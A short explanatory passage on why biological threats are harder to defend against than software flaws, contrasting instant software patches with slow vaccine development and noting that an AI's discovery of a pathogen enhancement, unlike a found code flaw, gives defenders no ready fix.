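Software repair is so effective because a programmer can correct a flaw once and the maker can copy the correction to millions of machines. Biological hazards are harder to defend against because nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Scientists have to develop a vaccine for a particular pathogen and test it on volunteers, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to one person after another. Masks and better ventilation work against many pathogens, but somebody still has to make the masks and install the ventilation.

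Defenders also learn less from the discovery of a biological danger than from the discovery of a software flaw. An AI model that finds a software flaw usually identifies the faulty code, so programmers can use the same finding as attackers to see what to change. If a model worked out how to make a virus more infectious, that discovery would not provide a vaccine against it.
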